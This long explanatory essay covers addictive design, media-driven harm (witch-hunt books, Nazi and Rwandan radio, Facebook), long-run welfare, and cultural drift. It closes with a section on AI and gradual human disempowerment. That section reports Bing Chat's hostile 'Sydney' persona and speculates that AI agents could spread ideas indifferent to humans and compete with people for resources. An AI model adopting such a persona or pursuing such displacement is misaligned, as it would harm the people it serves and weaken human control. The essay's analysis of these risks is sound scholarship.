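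The US Surgeon General confirmed in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required a mild warning on packets the next year, but the same law barred states from requiring stronger ones. Cigarette advertisements stayed on American television until 1971. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents that contradicted this testimony, and in 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

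Smoking among American adults fell from 42% in 1965 to about 10% in 2024. Higher taxes, smoking bans and changing manners all contributed. People can reverse even an addictive habit backed by a rich industry. But smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the fifty years after the Surgeon General's report, and more than a billion people worldwide still use tobacco.

### Courts and regulators turn to addictive design

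Lawsuits over social media have followed a similar path. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman through addictive design. In June a judge refused to overturn that $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns against celebrating the verdicts. Critics worry that courts can't easily separate the design of a feed from the speech it carries.

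In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company will also put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop sending them notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts.

The European Union has gone further in challenging how feeds work. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it added that the feed leads vulnerable users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness or body image. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says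 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". If the Commission confirms them, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

The Commission has also proposed two laws that are not yet in force. The Kids Act would bar children under 13 from social media and limit those aged 13 and 14 to an hour a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). The Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that these features would still be on by default. The Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting companies' business models. The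 default matters because people who don't notice a self-control problem are unlikely to look for the switch, and Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems.

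## What printing, radio and social media did for harmful ideas

A video feed takes up people's time, but it also carries ideas, as books and radio did. People have blamed each new medium for spreading hatred and panic. This is hard to check, because the ideas were usually already circulating and the medium often arrived during a war or a religious conflict. The best studies compare places a medium reached with similar places it didn't.

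| | Cost and speed | Who chooses what people get |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Far cheaper than copying by hand, but slow to transport | Printers, booksellers and buyers |
| Radio | Free to anyone near a receiver, and instant | Whoever controls the station |
| Social media | Free and instant, for people who post as well as readers | Users, and software that ranks the posts |

### The witch-hunters' handbook

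The first printing press began operating in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that by 1500 book prices had fallen by two-thirds and about 200 of more than 1,000 European cities had a press.

One of the new books was Heinrich Kramer's *Hammer of Witches* (1487). For centuries the Church had mostly discouraged witch trials, but Kramer urged judges in ordinary courts to hold them, and explained how to use torture and hearsay against suspects. Print carried these instructions to officials who had never met an inquisitor. Nuremberg's city council was consulting the book by 1489.

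Sociologists compared 553 Central European cities, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. A city was more likely to hold its first trial when printers had recently published more editions of Kramer's book. The odds were 30% higher with about three editions in the previous ten years than with one.

However, cities near the printers were no more likely to start witch trials than distant ones. This weakens the result, because the number of recent editions in any given year was the same for every city, so the comparison can't separate the book's influence from anything else that was changing across the region. The researchers reply that books travel, and that nobody knows where most copies went. They also considered whether printers were just meeting a local demand for witch-hunting. Only five of the nine cities that printed the book held any trials, and three of those held none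 after 1489. So local demand probably doesn't explain the printing, but the book alone clearly wasn't enough to start a hunt.

The example of other cities seems to have mattered more. A city was more likely to hold its first witch trial if there had been trials nearby or if it had more trading partners. Unusual weather made no difference, although terrible weather had preceded the witch hunt at Trier. The odds of a first trial were 82% lower for cities in the Hanseatic League, a merchant alliance, but many of these cities were also far from the main religious conflicts.

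### What else the presses printed

People also learned arithmetic from books printed on the same presses. Dittmar found that cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the following century than similar cities without one, though they had not been growing faster beforehand. Printers might still have picked cities with good prospects, so Dittmar also used each city's distance from Mainz to check the result. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to print, and the craft spread outwards as they moved away. Distance from Mainz therefore predicts which cities got a press early, but not how fast they had grown before.

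Printers published hundreds of manuals for merchants between 1480 and 1550, with exercises on interest, exchange rates and sharing profits. Ports gained most, presumably because they had the most trade where these skills could be used. Cheap books also helped some poor people, such as Thomas Platter, who began school at 18 after wandering Europe without money. He worked as a rope maker to pay for books and eventually became a professor and printer.

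City growth is an imperfect measure of benefit. More people died than were born in these cities, so they grew only by attracting migrants, and some of that growth may have come at the expense of other places. Economists have looked for an effect on the productivity of whole economies and have not found one. Still, there is better evidence that printing cities gained than that the book affected witch trials.

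### German radio changes sides

Radio gave one speaker access to millions of people at once, so its effects depended heavily on who controlled it. Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared German districts with better and worse reception. From 1929 the Weimar Republic broadcast political news that favoured the government, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts favoured the Nazis instead, and by the election five weeks later they were winning the party votes.

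Nazi radio later led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities, especially in places with a history of antisemitism going back as far as the massacres during the Black Death. In places where antisemitism had been rare, the propaganda backfired. This fits Hugo Mercier's view that people judge a message by what they already believe.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had launched the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. It also made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

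*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much difference the radio station RTLM made. Hills block radio signals, so how well a village received RTLM had little to do with its politics. Where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation higher, courts later prosecuted 12% to 13% more people for violence. Coverage by another station, which did not call for killing, had no such effect.

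Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, or 10% of the total. The effect was much larger among militias and other organised killers.

| | Number prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Organised violence, mainly by militias | 77,000 | 22,000 (29%) |
| Violence by other individuals | 432,000 | 29,000 (7%) |

Of the 22,000 people in the first row, 16,000 took part because people in neighbouring villages could hear RTLM. This suggests that the station stirred up a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

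Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that most accounts exaggerate RTLM's influence. In a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, nobody named radio as the main reason for taking part. Most had joined after an official, another local figure or a group of violent men approached them face to face. The surviving recordings are most extreme from mid-May, when most victims were already dead. Straus calls the effect of radio "marginal but real" and reaches much the same conclusion in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

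The two accounts conflict less than they seem. When Straus asked directly whether radio had led people to take part, 15% said yes, not far from Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%. Some of the other respondents may have followed a neighbour who had been listening.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. People in this part of Africa often took radios to the fields, and many Rwandan fields were on slopes where reception was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. But if villages with poor reception got the message anyway, comparing them with villages that had good reception would understate RTLM's effect.

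More damagingly, Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not help it predict participation in places it hadn't been fitted to. An analysis that grouped the same data into larger districts also found no significant link between reception and the level of killing. An effect of 10% could be too small for such tests to detect, but the figure is still much less certain than the precise number of perpetrators makes it look.

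### A soap opera about reconciliation

Ten years after the genocide, a charity tried to reconcile Rwandans with a radio soap opera. *New Dawn* was about two communities that fight, and a boy and girl from opposite sides who fall in love and start a movement for peace. Paluck's *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* reports a year-long test of the show, with a control group that listened to a soap opera about health.

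The programme hardly changed listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed what they thought other Rwandans did and approved of, on subjects such as marrying outside one's group. It also changed how they behaved. At the end of the study, the researchers gave each group a stereo and tapes of the programme to share. Control groups tended to leave them with a local official, while groups that had heard *New Dawn* argued more and were more likely to manage them together.

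RTLM may have worked in a similar way. Someone who hears that the government approves of attacks on their neighbours may join in without coming to think any worse of those neighbours. Paluck's results don't show that a drama could prevent a massacre, since nobody was organising one at the time. The groups also discussed the programme, so some of the effect may have come from the discussion.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees

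Germany took in about a million asylum seekers in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them rose. In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) used posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD to track hostility to refugees over time. When hostile posts increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used social media. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that they compared towns with similar levels of right-wing activity, and that the effect was strongest for violent crimes such as arson and assault.

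The most convincing evidence comes from Facebook and internet outages. In a 2019 draft, Müller and Schwarz report that major outages eliminated the link between social media use and attacks on refugees. They also report that the link was weaker when other big news distracted people, and that posts unrelated to refugees showed no such link.

Nobody timed the outages around events involving refugees, so they come close to a natural experiment. But they were short, and an attacker who stayed home one week might have acted the next, so we can't infer from the results how many attacks Germany would have had without Facebook.

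### What happens when people leave

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004, then spread from college to college. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared surveys of students' mental health before and after it arrived, using colleges that didn't have it yet as a control. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The most likely reason is that students compared themselves with others who seemed to be having a better time. Facebook had no phone app then, and no news feed for nearly all of this period, so today's ranking software can't have caused the decline.

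Other researchers have paid people to deactivate their accounts. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran one experiment before the 2018 American elections and a larger one in 2020 with a team that included Meta employees.

| Deactivated account | Length | Improvement in emotional well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 week | 0.06 |
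| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks, compared with 1 week | 0.04 |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the 2018 study, people who left Facebook also became less polarised on political issues, but they knew less about the news. In the 2020 study, which had about 35,000 participants, leaving had no significant effect on polarisation.

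The experiments can't show what would happen if everyone left, because the participants' friends were still online. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the teenagers who developed tics after watching videos of people with tics.

### Changing the order of the feed

With printing and radio, everyone got the same book or broadcast. Social media's ranking software can give each user a different selection of posts, so researchers can test the effect of the selection separately from that of the medium. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months the users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

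Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,250 users of X, formerly Twitter, a browser extension that used AI to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, the extension moved these posts up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of them made people about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. The researchers say a change of this size normally takes about three years. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last or grow.

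Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who switched away from it did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts' posts after they switched. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the other party.

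This is a problem for regulators who want to let people turn ranking off. A user who has spent years with a ranked feed may have built a list of accounts that post much of what the ranking would have selected.

### Old hatreds and slow corrections

Printing, radio and social media spread hostility that already existed. Europeans feared harmful magic before Gutenberg, and the persecution of Jews in Germany was centuries older than radio. The media changed what people could do with an existing idea. Kramer's book gave courts a procedure to follow. RTLM let supporters of a genocide speak to listeners in many places at once during the killing, though much of the country had poor reception or none. Ranked feeds can select posts for each person separately, which no printer or broadcaster could do, and so can show hostile posts to the people most likely to respond to them.

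Recovery usually came from outside the medium that had spread the harmful idea. The physician Johann Weyer published an attack on the witch trials in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee published another in 1631, but the trials declined mainly as higher courts and rulers demanded better evidence and took control of local judges. Britain repealed its laws against witchcraft only in 1736, almost 250 years after Kramer's book. Harmful radio broadcasts ended sooner, but through war. Nazi broadcasting ended with Germany's defeat, and RTLM stopped when Tutsi-led rebels won the war in Rwanda. In May 1994, American officials had considered jamming RTLM but rejected the idea, partly because of the cost.

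There is less evidence that people learned to distrust a medium in time to protect themselves. Rwandans were already suspicious of the state station, Radio Rwanda, which had told them little about the war with the rebels, but they regarded RTLM as credible. RTLM played popular music, took calls from listeners and passed on gossip. On the morning after the president's death, it reported the news while Radio Rwanda played classical music.

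## Does the long-run record show culture tracking human interests?

Researchers study witch hunts and hate radio because both did great harm, so these cases can't show how well culture has served people on average. Long-run figures on health, income and freedom give a better idea, and most have improved enormously over the past two centuries.

The clearest gain is that far more children now live to adulthood. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson (2013) collected records from past societies and found that about a quarter of infants died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Today just under 4% die before they turn five. That death rate has fallen by more than 60% since 1990, according to the United Nations report *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (UN IGME, 2026). Still, 4.9 million young children died in 2024, and WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths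 slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) reports that the decline has slowed sharply since 2015.

| | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 46 years (1950) | 74 years (2026) |
| People in extreme poverty | More than 40% (1990) | About 10% (2025) |
| Adults who can read and write | About 12% (1820) | About 87% |

The life expectancy figures are United Nations estimates that appear in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026). The poverty figures come from the World Bank, and the literacy figures come from economic historians and UNESCO.

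Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1800, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has fallen too. Western Europe's homicide rate fell from tens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one today.

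### What farming did to farmers

These gains occurred in less than 2% of the time since people began farming, about 12,000 years ago. For most of the remaining time, the best evidence of how people lived is their bones.

Adults who were hungry or often ill as children tend to be short. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height around the move to farming in 14 analyses from several continents. Early farmers in parts of Europe were about 1.5 inches shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, according to Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022). That study also used ancient DNA to check that the farmers had not simply inherited genes for being short. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 skeletons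 from central and southeastern Europe and found that growth took about 6,000 years to recover. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a higher risk of famine, and the infections that spread in settled villages.

Farming wasn't the only cause, and its effect varied by region. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart et al., 2023) found that in the central Mediterranean, population boomed when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago, and height reached its lowest point about 1,600 years later. But people there had been getting shorter for thousands of years before they farmed. In some other regions, height stayed the same or rose.

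Skeletons can also be a misleading guide to health because disease takes time to mark bone. Someone who dies quickly leaves a clean skeleton, while someone strong enough to survive for years leaves a damaged one. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) explains that a healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking remains. Average height can mislead too, because if farming kept some frail children alive, they could have lowered the average without anyone being worse off. Life before farming wasn't easy either, since *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts life expectancy among early foragers at 20 to 40 years. The skeletons give no sign that thousands of years of better food production made people much better off, though they don't prove that farming made life worse everywhere.

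### Where the extra food went

Thomas Malthus offered an explanation in 1798. When people find a way to grow more food, more of their children survive. The larger population then has to share the same land until each person has no more than before. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, express the effect of crowding as

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is land, L is the number of workers, and α sets how strongly crowding lowers wages. Suppose α is one half. An invention that doubles productivity doubles wages at first. If the population then grows to four times its old size, wages are back where they started. The invention has produced four times as many people, each as poor as before.

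England followed this pattern for centuries. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor (2011) found a similar pattern across countries in 1500, when places with better land and technology had denser populations but not clearly higher incomes.

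But Malthus's mechanism was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of incomes raised population growth by only three to six percentage points a decade, and that England took more than a century to regain half the people it lost to a plague. A productive society could therefore stay well above its usual standard of living for generations.

Customs could also keep wages up. In northwestern Europe, many women married in their mid-twenties or not at all, which reduced births and crowding. This custom probably benefited living people, but left them with fewer descendants. Wages are also a crude measure of welfare, since the English labourers who earned so much in 1450 had lost much of their families.

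### Is war in decline?

Pinker also argues that war has become less deadly, citing the absence of war between great powers since the mid-twentieth century. Statisticians disagree about whether this "long peace" reflects a real change or chance.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years afterwards. He then simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, drawing each war's size at random from the sizes of the real wars. In 62% of these histories, there was a lull at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He estimates that the present pattern would have to continue for about another century to be good evidence that the risk had changed.

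The lull proves so little because a few wars account for most war deaths. Clauset asks readers to imagine that Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars do, but had the same average as now. More than half of Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could walk past thousands of the tiny people without learning anything about whether a giant was next.

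Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years and found no trend in how often large ones broke out since 1500. They estimate that the true average death toll of large conflicts is about twice the recorded average, because the historical record doesn't yet include the worst wars that could happen.

Pinker and the economist Michael Spagat replied that failing to find a change does not show that nothing changed. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for changes without specifying their dates in advance. They found shifts around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994, whether or not they adjusted deaths for world population. Pinker prefers adjusting for population because it approximates one person's risk of being killed. Clauset objects that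 world population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes war appear to decline.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate once they began. The decades since 1950 have been calmer than the era of the world wars, but nobody can yet tell whether the risk of another war on that scale has fallen. The decline in murder is much better established, because it doesn't depend on a handful of events.

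### Reasoning or comfort

The abolition of slavery involved a change in what people thought was right. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning can produce such changes. People who live together have to justify their actions in terms that others can accept, and self-interest alone isn't enough. Someone who grants that a neighbour's suffering matters as much as their own has no consistent reason to ignore a stranger's. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) notes that very different societies have moved in the same direction on slavery, torture and women's rights, and thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually discovering moral truths.

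Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on living conditions in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people evolved to adjust their morality to their surroundings. People care mainly about their own group where strangers bring disease or raids, and are freer to care about outsiders where life is safe. If so, moral progress can reverse when life gets harder, or when someone persuades people that their neighbours are a threat, as the radio station RTLM did in Rwanda.

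British abolition fits both accounts. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions against the slave trade, many of them from places with nothing to gain. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's later campaign against the trade cost the country nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. Self-interest doesn't easily explain that expense, though Britain was rich enough to bear it. Huemer's argument from agreement between societies is weaker than it looks, because the societies weren't independent. The British navy forced Brazil to stop importing slaves in 1850, and many governments copied more powerful ones. In what is now Haiti, enslaved people rose up in 1791 and freed themselves without waiting for anyone's moral views to improve.

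### Does the past only look worse?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks moral progress is largely an illusion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that people judge past societies by how far those societies' values were from their own, so the further back a society is, the worse it looks. Future values will differ from ours too, so by our standards we should expect things to get worse from here rather than keep improving.

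A simple model supports him. Suppose a society's values move one step in a random direction each generation. The typical distance between the values of two generations is then the square root of the number of generations separating them. Sixteen generations ago, values were typically four steps from today's, and four generations ago they were typically two steps away. People judging the past by their own values would see steady improvement, although nothing had improved. Four generations from now, values would typically be two steps from today's again.

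The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that this assumes there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If morality is more like science, then keeping everyone's beliefs as they were in the year 1000 would have preserved many errors. Duvenaud accepted the point.

We can test some changes without settling that question by asking whether people in the past would have welcomed them. Parents in ancient Mesopotamia hung up amulets against Lamashtu, a demon they blamed for killing babies. The historian Lawrence Stone thought that English parents once kept an emotional distance from children who might soon die, but Linda Pollock (1983) read hundreds of diaries and memoirs and found that parents loved and mourned their children much as they do now. The fall in child deaths is therefore progress by their values as well as ours. Enslaved people wanted to be free, so they would have welcomed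 abolition, though their owners would not have.

Other changes, such as the spread of unbelief, fail this test. A devout Christian in 1300 believed that dying without faith could mean eternal punishment, and would have thought the loss of faith a catastrophe that longer lives couldn't make up for. Duvenaud's argument is a good reason to distrust claims of progress in religion or sexual morality, but it doesn't cast doubt on the gains in survival.

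### Hanson's case for cultural drift

Robin Hanson agrees that technology is improving quickly. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that the problem is norms that nobody can easily change alone, such as those about when to marry or what earns respect.

Hanson argues that three hundred years ago, selection kept such norms adaptive. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which resisted change and lived in surroundings that changed slowly. War, famine or disease weakened any culture that adopted ruinous norms, and its neighbours took over. Since then, nation states and a global elite have absorbed most of these cultures, and those that remain rarely die out. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson uses the term *cultural drift* for changes in norms that selection no longer keeps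 adaptive.

Price's equation shows why the loss of variety matters. A single world culture has no other groups to differ from, so cultural traits spread only by winning followers within it.

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility, and that evidence has become stronger. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a new paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They conclude that global fertility is now probably below the roughly 2.2 births per woman needed to keep the population steady. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations does. They examined income, housing costs, childcare and women's education, and found that none could account for the pattern. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* adds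 their warning that fertility is only a few hundredths of a child below the replacement rate, too small a gap to determine the exact year it fell below.

Hanson expects small religious groups with large families to eventually make up most of the world's population. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers double roughly every twenty years. At that rate there would be 13 billion of them in three centuries. Growth will surely slow before then, but a small difference in fertility could quickly change the makeup of the population.

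### Was the old selection kind?

The philosophical essay *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks for whom cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace everyone else, selection between cultures is working as it should. Hanson answered in the comments that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it. That is a fair reason to worry, but adaptive norms don't necessarily protect what people value either.

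The standards set out earlier lead to different conclusions here, as they did for small families. Hanson suggests that modern people are drifting back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, domination and work. He lists these changes among the signs that selection has weakened, though most people would call them improvements.

Past selection between cultures was also harsh. Duvenaud cites the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected sex and violence, as a culture that selection removed. But only the sect's spiritual elite had to be celibate, and ordinary Cathars married and had children. The sect disappeared because the Church launched a crusade against it in 1209 and inquisitors hunted down the survivors. Selection of this kind favours groups that are better at killing. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence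 of Large-Scale Cooperation*, likewise traces cooperation in large societies to conflict and social hierarchy.

Nor was this selection clearly effective. Hanson writes that neighbours quickly replaced a culture that went wrong. But the New Guinea records suggest that helpful norms took centuries to spread this way, and foot-binding lasted through many generations of such selection. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, propose that migration and economic change have repeatedly left people with customs that no longer suited them. In their theory, people adapt partly by changing what they teach their children and by borrowing from others, so a culture can improve without dying out.

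Hanson's best reply is that a culture must last to serve anyone. A shrinking population also means fewer workers to support the old and, he argues, fewer inventors. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic critique, quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who doubt that innovation would suffer much because they think it now depends less on population size than on universities and other specialised institutions.

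### What produced the gains

The history of smallpox shows what such institutions add. People in parts of Africa, Asia and the Ottoman Empire had long protected children by scratching a little material from a smallpox sore into the skin. This practice was cultural evolution of the old kind, and it worked, but for centuries it reached only some places. An enslaved African named Onesimus described it to the Boston minister Cotton Mather, who urged local doctors to try it in the epidemic of 1721. One of them, Zabdiel Boylston, inoculated about 240 people and counted the results. About 2% died, compared with 14% of those who caught smallpox naturally. Edward Jenner tested a safer vaccine in 1796, and by 1980 an international campaign had eradicated the disease.

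The useful idea came from tradition, but spreading it to everyone took records, published comparisons and public health services. The same is true of most of the fall in child deaths, which followed sewers, vaccines and the germ theory of disease. Abolition needed a different kind of correction, through collecting testimony, petitioning a parliament or revolting.

Political reform can't fully explain England's growth. Bouscasse and colleagues found that English productivity began to grow around 1600, almost a century before the revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament. They consider printing and the spread of literacy among the plausible causes. Growth raised living standards for so long partly because steam power made land less important, and partly because families eventually became smaller. In Malthus's model, people would have used the extra income to have more children. The norm of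 small families, which Hanson regards as the clearest sign of drift, therefore helped better techniques make people richer.

These institutions are products of culture, so the gains did come from cultural evolution in a broad sense. But over about ten thousand years, copying, migration and the death of unlucky groups mostly increased the number of farmers rather than their living standards. The large gains came after people developed ways to notice when something was failing and change it deliberately.

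Noticing a problem isn't always enough to fix it. Governments measure fertility carefully, and surveys show that many people have fewer children than they want. Singapore has paid parents to have children for more than twenty years and has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget. Its fertility rate still fell from 1.24 to 0.87 between 2015 and 2025.

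## Does AI bring a new misalignment or intensify an old one?

Until recently, people carried every custom and ran the institutions that corrected the bad ones. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take over both roles. The paper and Kulveit's later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, describe four changes, of which only the first would remove the limit on how much an idea can harm people and still persist.

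| Change | Earlier parallel | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas can spread without human carriers | None | Goes, once machines can also keep themselves running |
| AI makes and tests variants faster | Printing, radio, social media | Stays, but more harm can happen before people react |
| AI tunes content to human weaknesses | Gambling machines, video feeds | Stays |
| AI output returns as training data | Books that repeat the errors of older books | Stays while people choose what to publish and train on |

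Using AI output as training data has already had odd results. In May 2024 Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese wouldn't slide off. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Kulveit and colleagues see Sydney as an early example of a cultural variant that spreads partly because AI systems reproduce it easily. But people did most of the spreading, and AI companies now usually adjust their models to suppress it.

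### A virus with another host

Kulveit argues that if ideas spread mainly among AIs, they could be as deadly to people as a hantavirus carried by deer mice in North America. The virus barely harms the mice, but people can catch it from dust the mice contaminate, and it kills more than a third of those who develop the lung disease it causes. These deaths don't slow the virus down, because people almost never pass it on.

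The formula for R0, the number of converts an average carrier makes, gives the same result. Suppose each AI agent holding an idea passes it to an average of 1.2 other agents. The idea will keep spreading among agents even if every person who adopts it dies the next day.

For now, AI agents depend on people to build the chips, run the power stations and pay for the computing, so an idea that ruined everyone would eventually stop the agents too. But this dependence protects only as many people as it takes to keep the agents running.

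One of Kulveit's readers noted that such ideas would be indifferent to people rather than hostile. An indifferent thing can still do harm, as hantavirus does when it kills people, though nothing selects it for killing them and most people are never exposed to it. The harm an indifferent idea does depends on how often it affects people's lives and whether its carriers compete with people for anything.

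David Duvenaud expects this competition to come eventually. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined a family living comfortably on an acre of land while a much larger machine economy grows around it. Once land or energy becomes scarce, others start to see the family as wasting resources that could support millions of digital minds. The interviewer replied that space has far more resources than Earth, so AIs could easily agree to leave people some of the planet. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. He compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might protect the forest, but if nobody is in charge, whoever lives next to the last few trees has a reason to clear them.

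Kulveit worries less about ideas that tell people to destroy themselves than about ideas that persuade people to spend their resources helping AI spread those same ideas. A mild precedent came in August 2025, when OpenAI tried to replace its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 but brought the old model back because so many users had become attached to it. OpenAI didn't withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Duvenaud acknowledged that this wasn't disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it, but the episode does show that people will campaign to keep an AI running.

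One of Kulveit's readers asks why ideas that spread among AIs should favour AIs at all. Useless remedies spread among people, and the ideas that spread best among AIs might be just as useless to AIs. Those ideas could be very strange without being designed to take anything from people. This is a good reason to doubt that AI culture would be organised against humanity, but no reason to expect it to be good for people.

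### AI as another market or bureaucracy

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like libraries, markets and bureaucracies, rather than minds in the making. Farrell and Shalizi develop the argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Farrell and Shalizi start from the idea that modern societies are too complicated for anyone to understand in full, so people rely on simplified summaries. A price summarises information about how scarce something is and how much people want it, a census summarises a population, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text. They say that a chatbot user is really in a relationship with all the people who wrote that text, though the user seems to be dealing with a machine.

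Farrell and Shalizi argue that institutions were failing people long before AI. In their account, markets, bureaucracies and even democracies have replaced more intimate ways of living with vast systems that are "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to individuals. They joke that the Singularity, the moment when technology is supposed to transform human life, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They expect AI to solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones, as earlier social technologies did.

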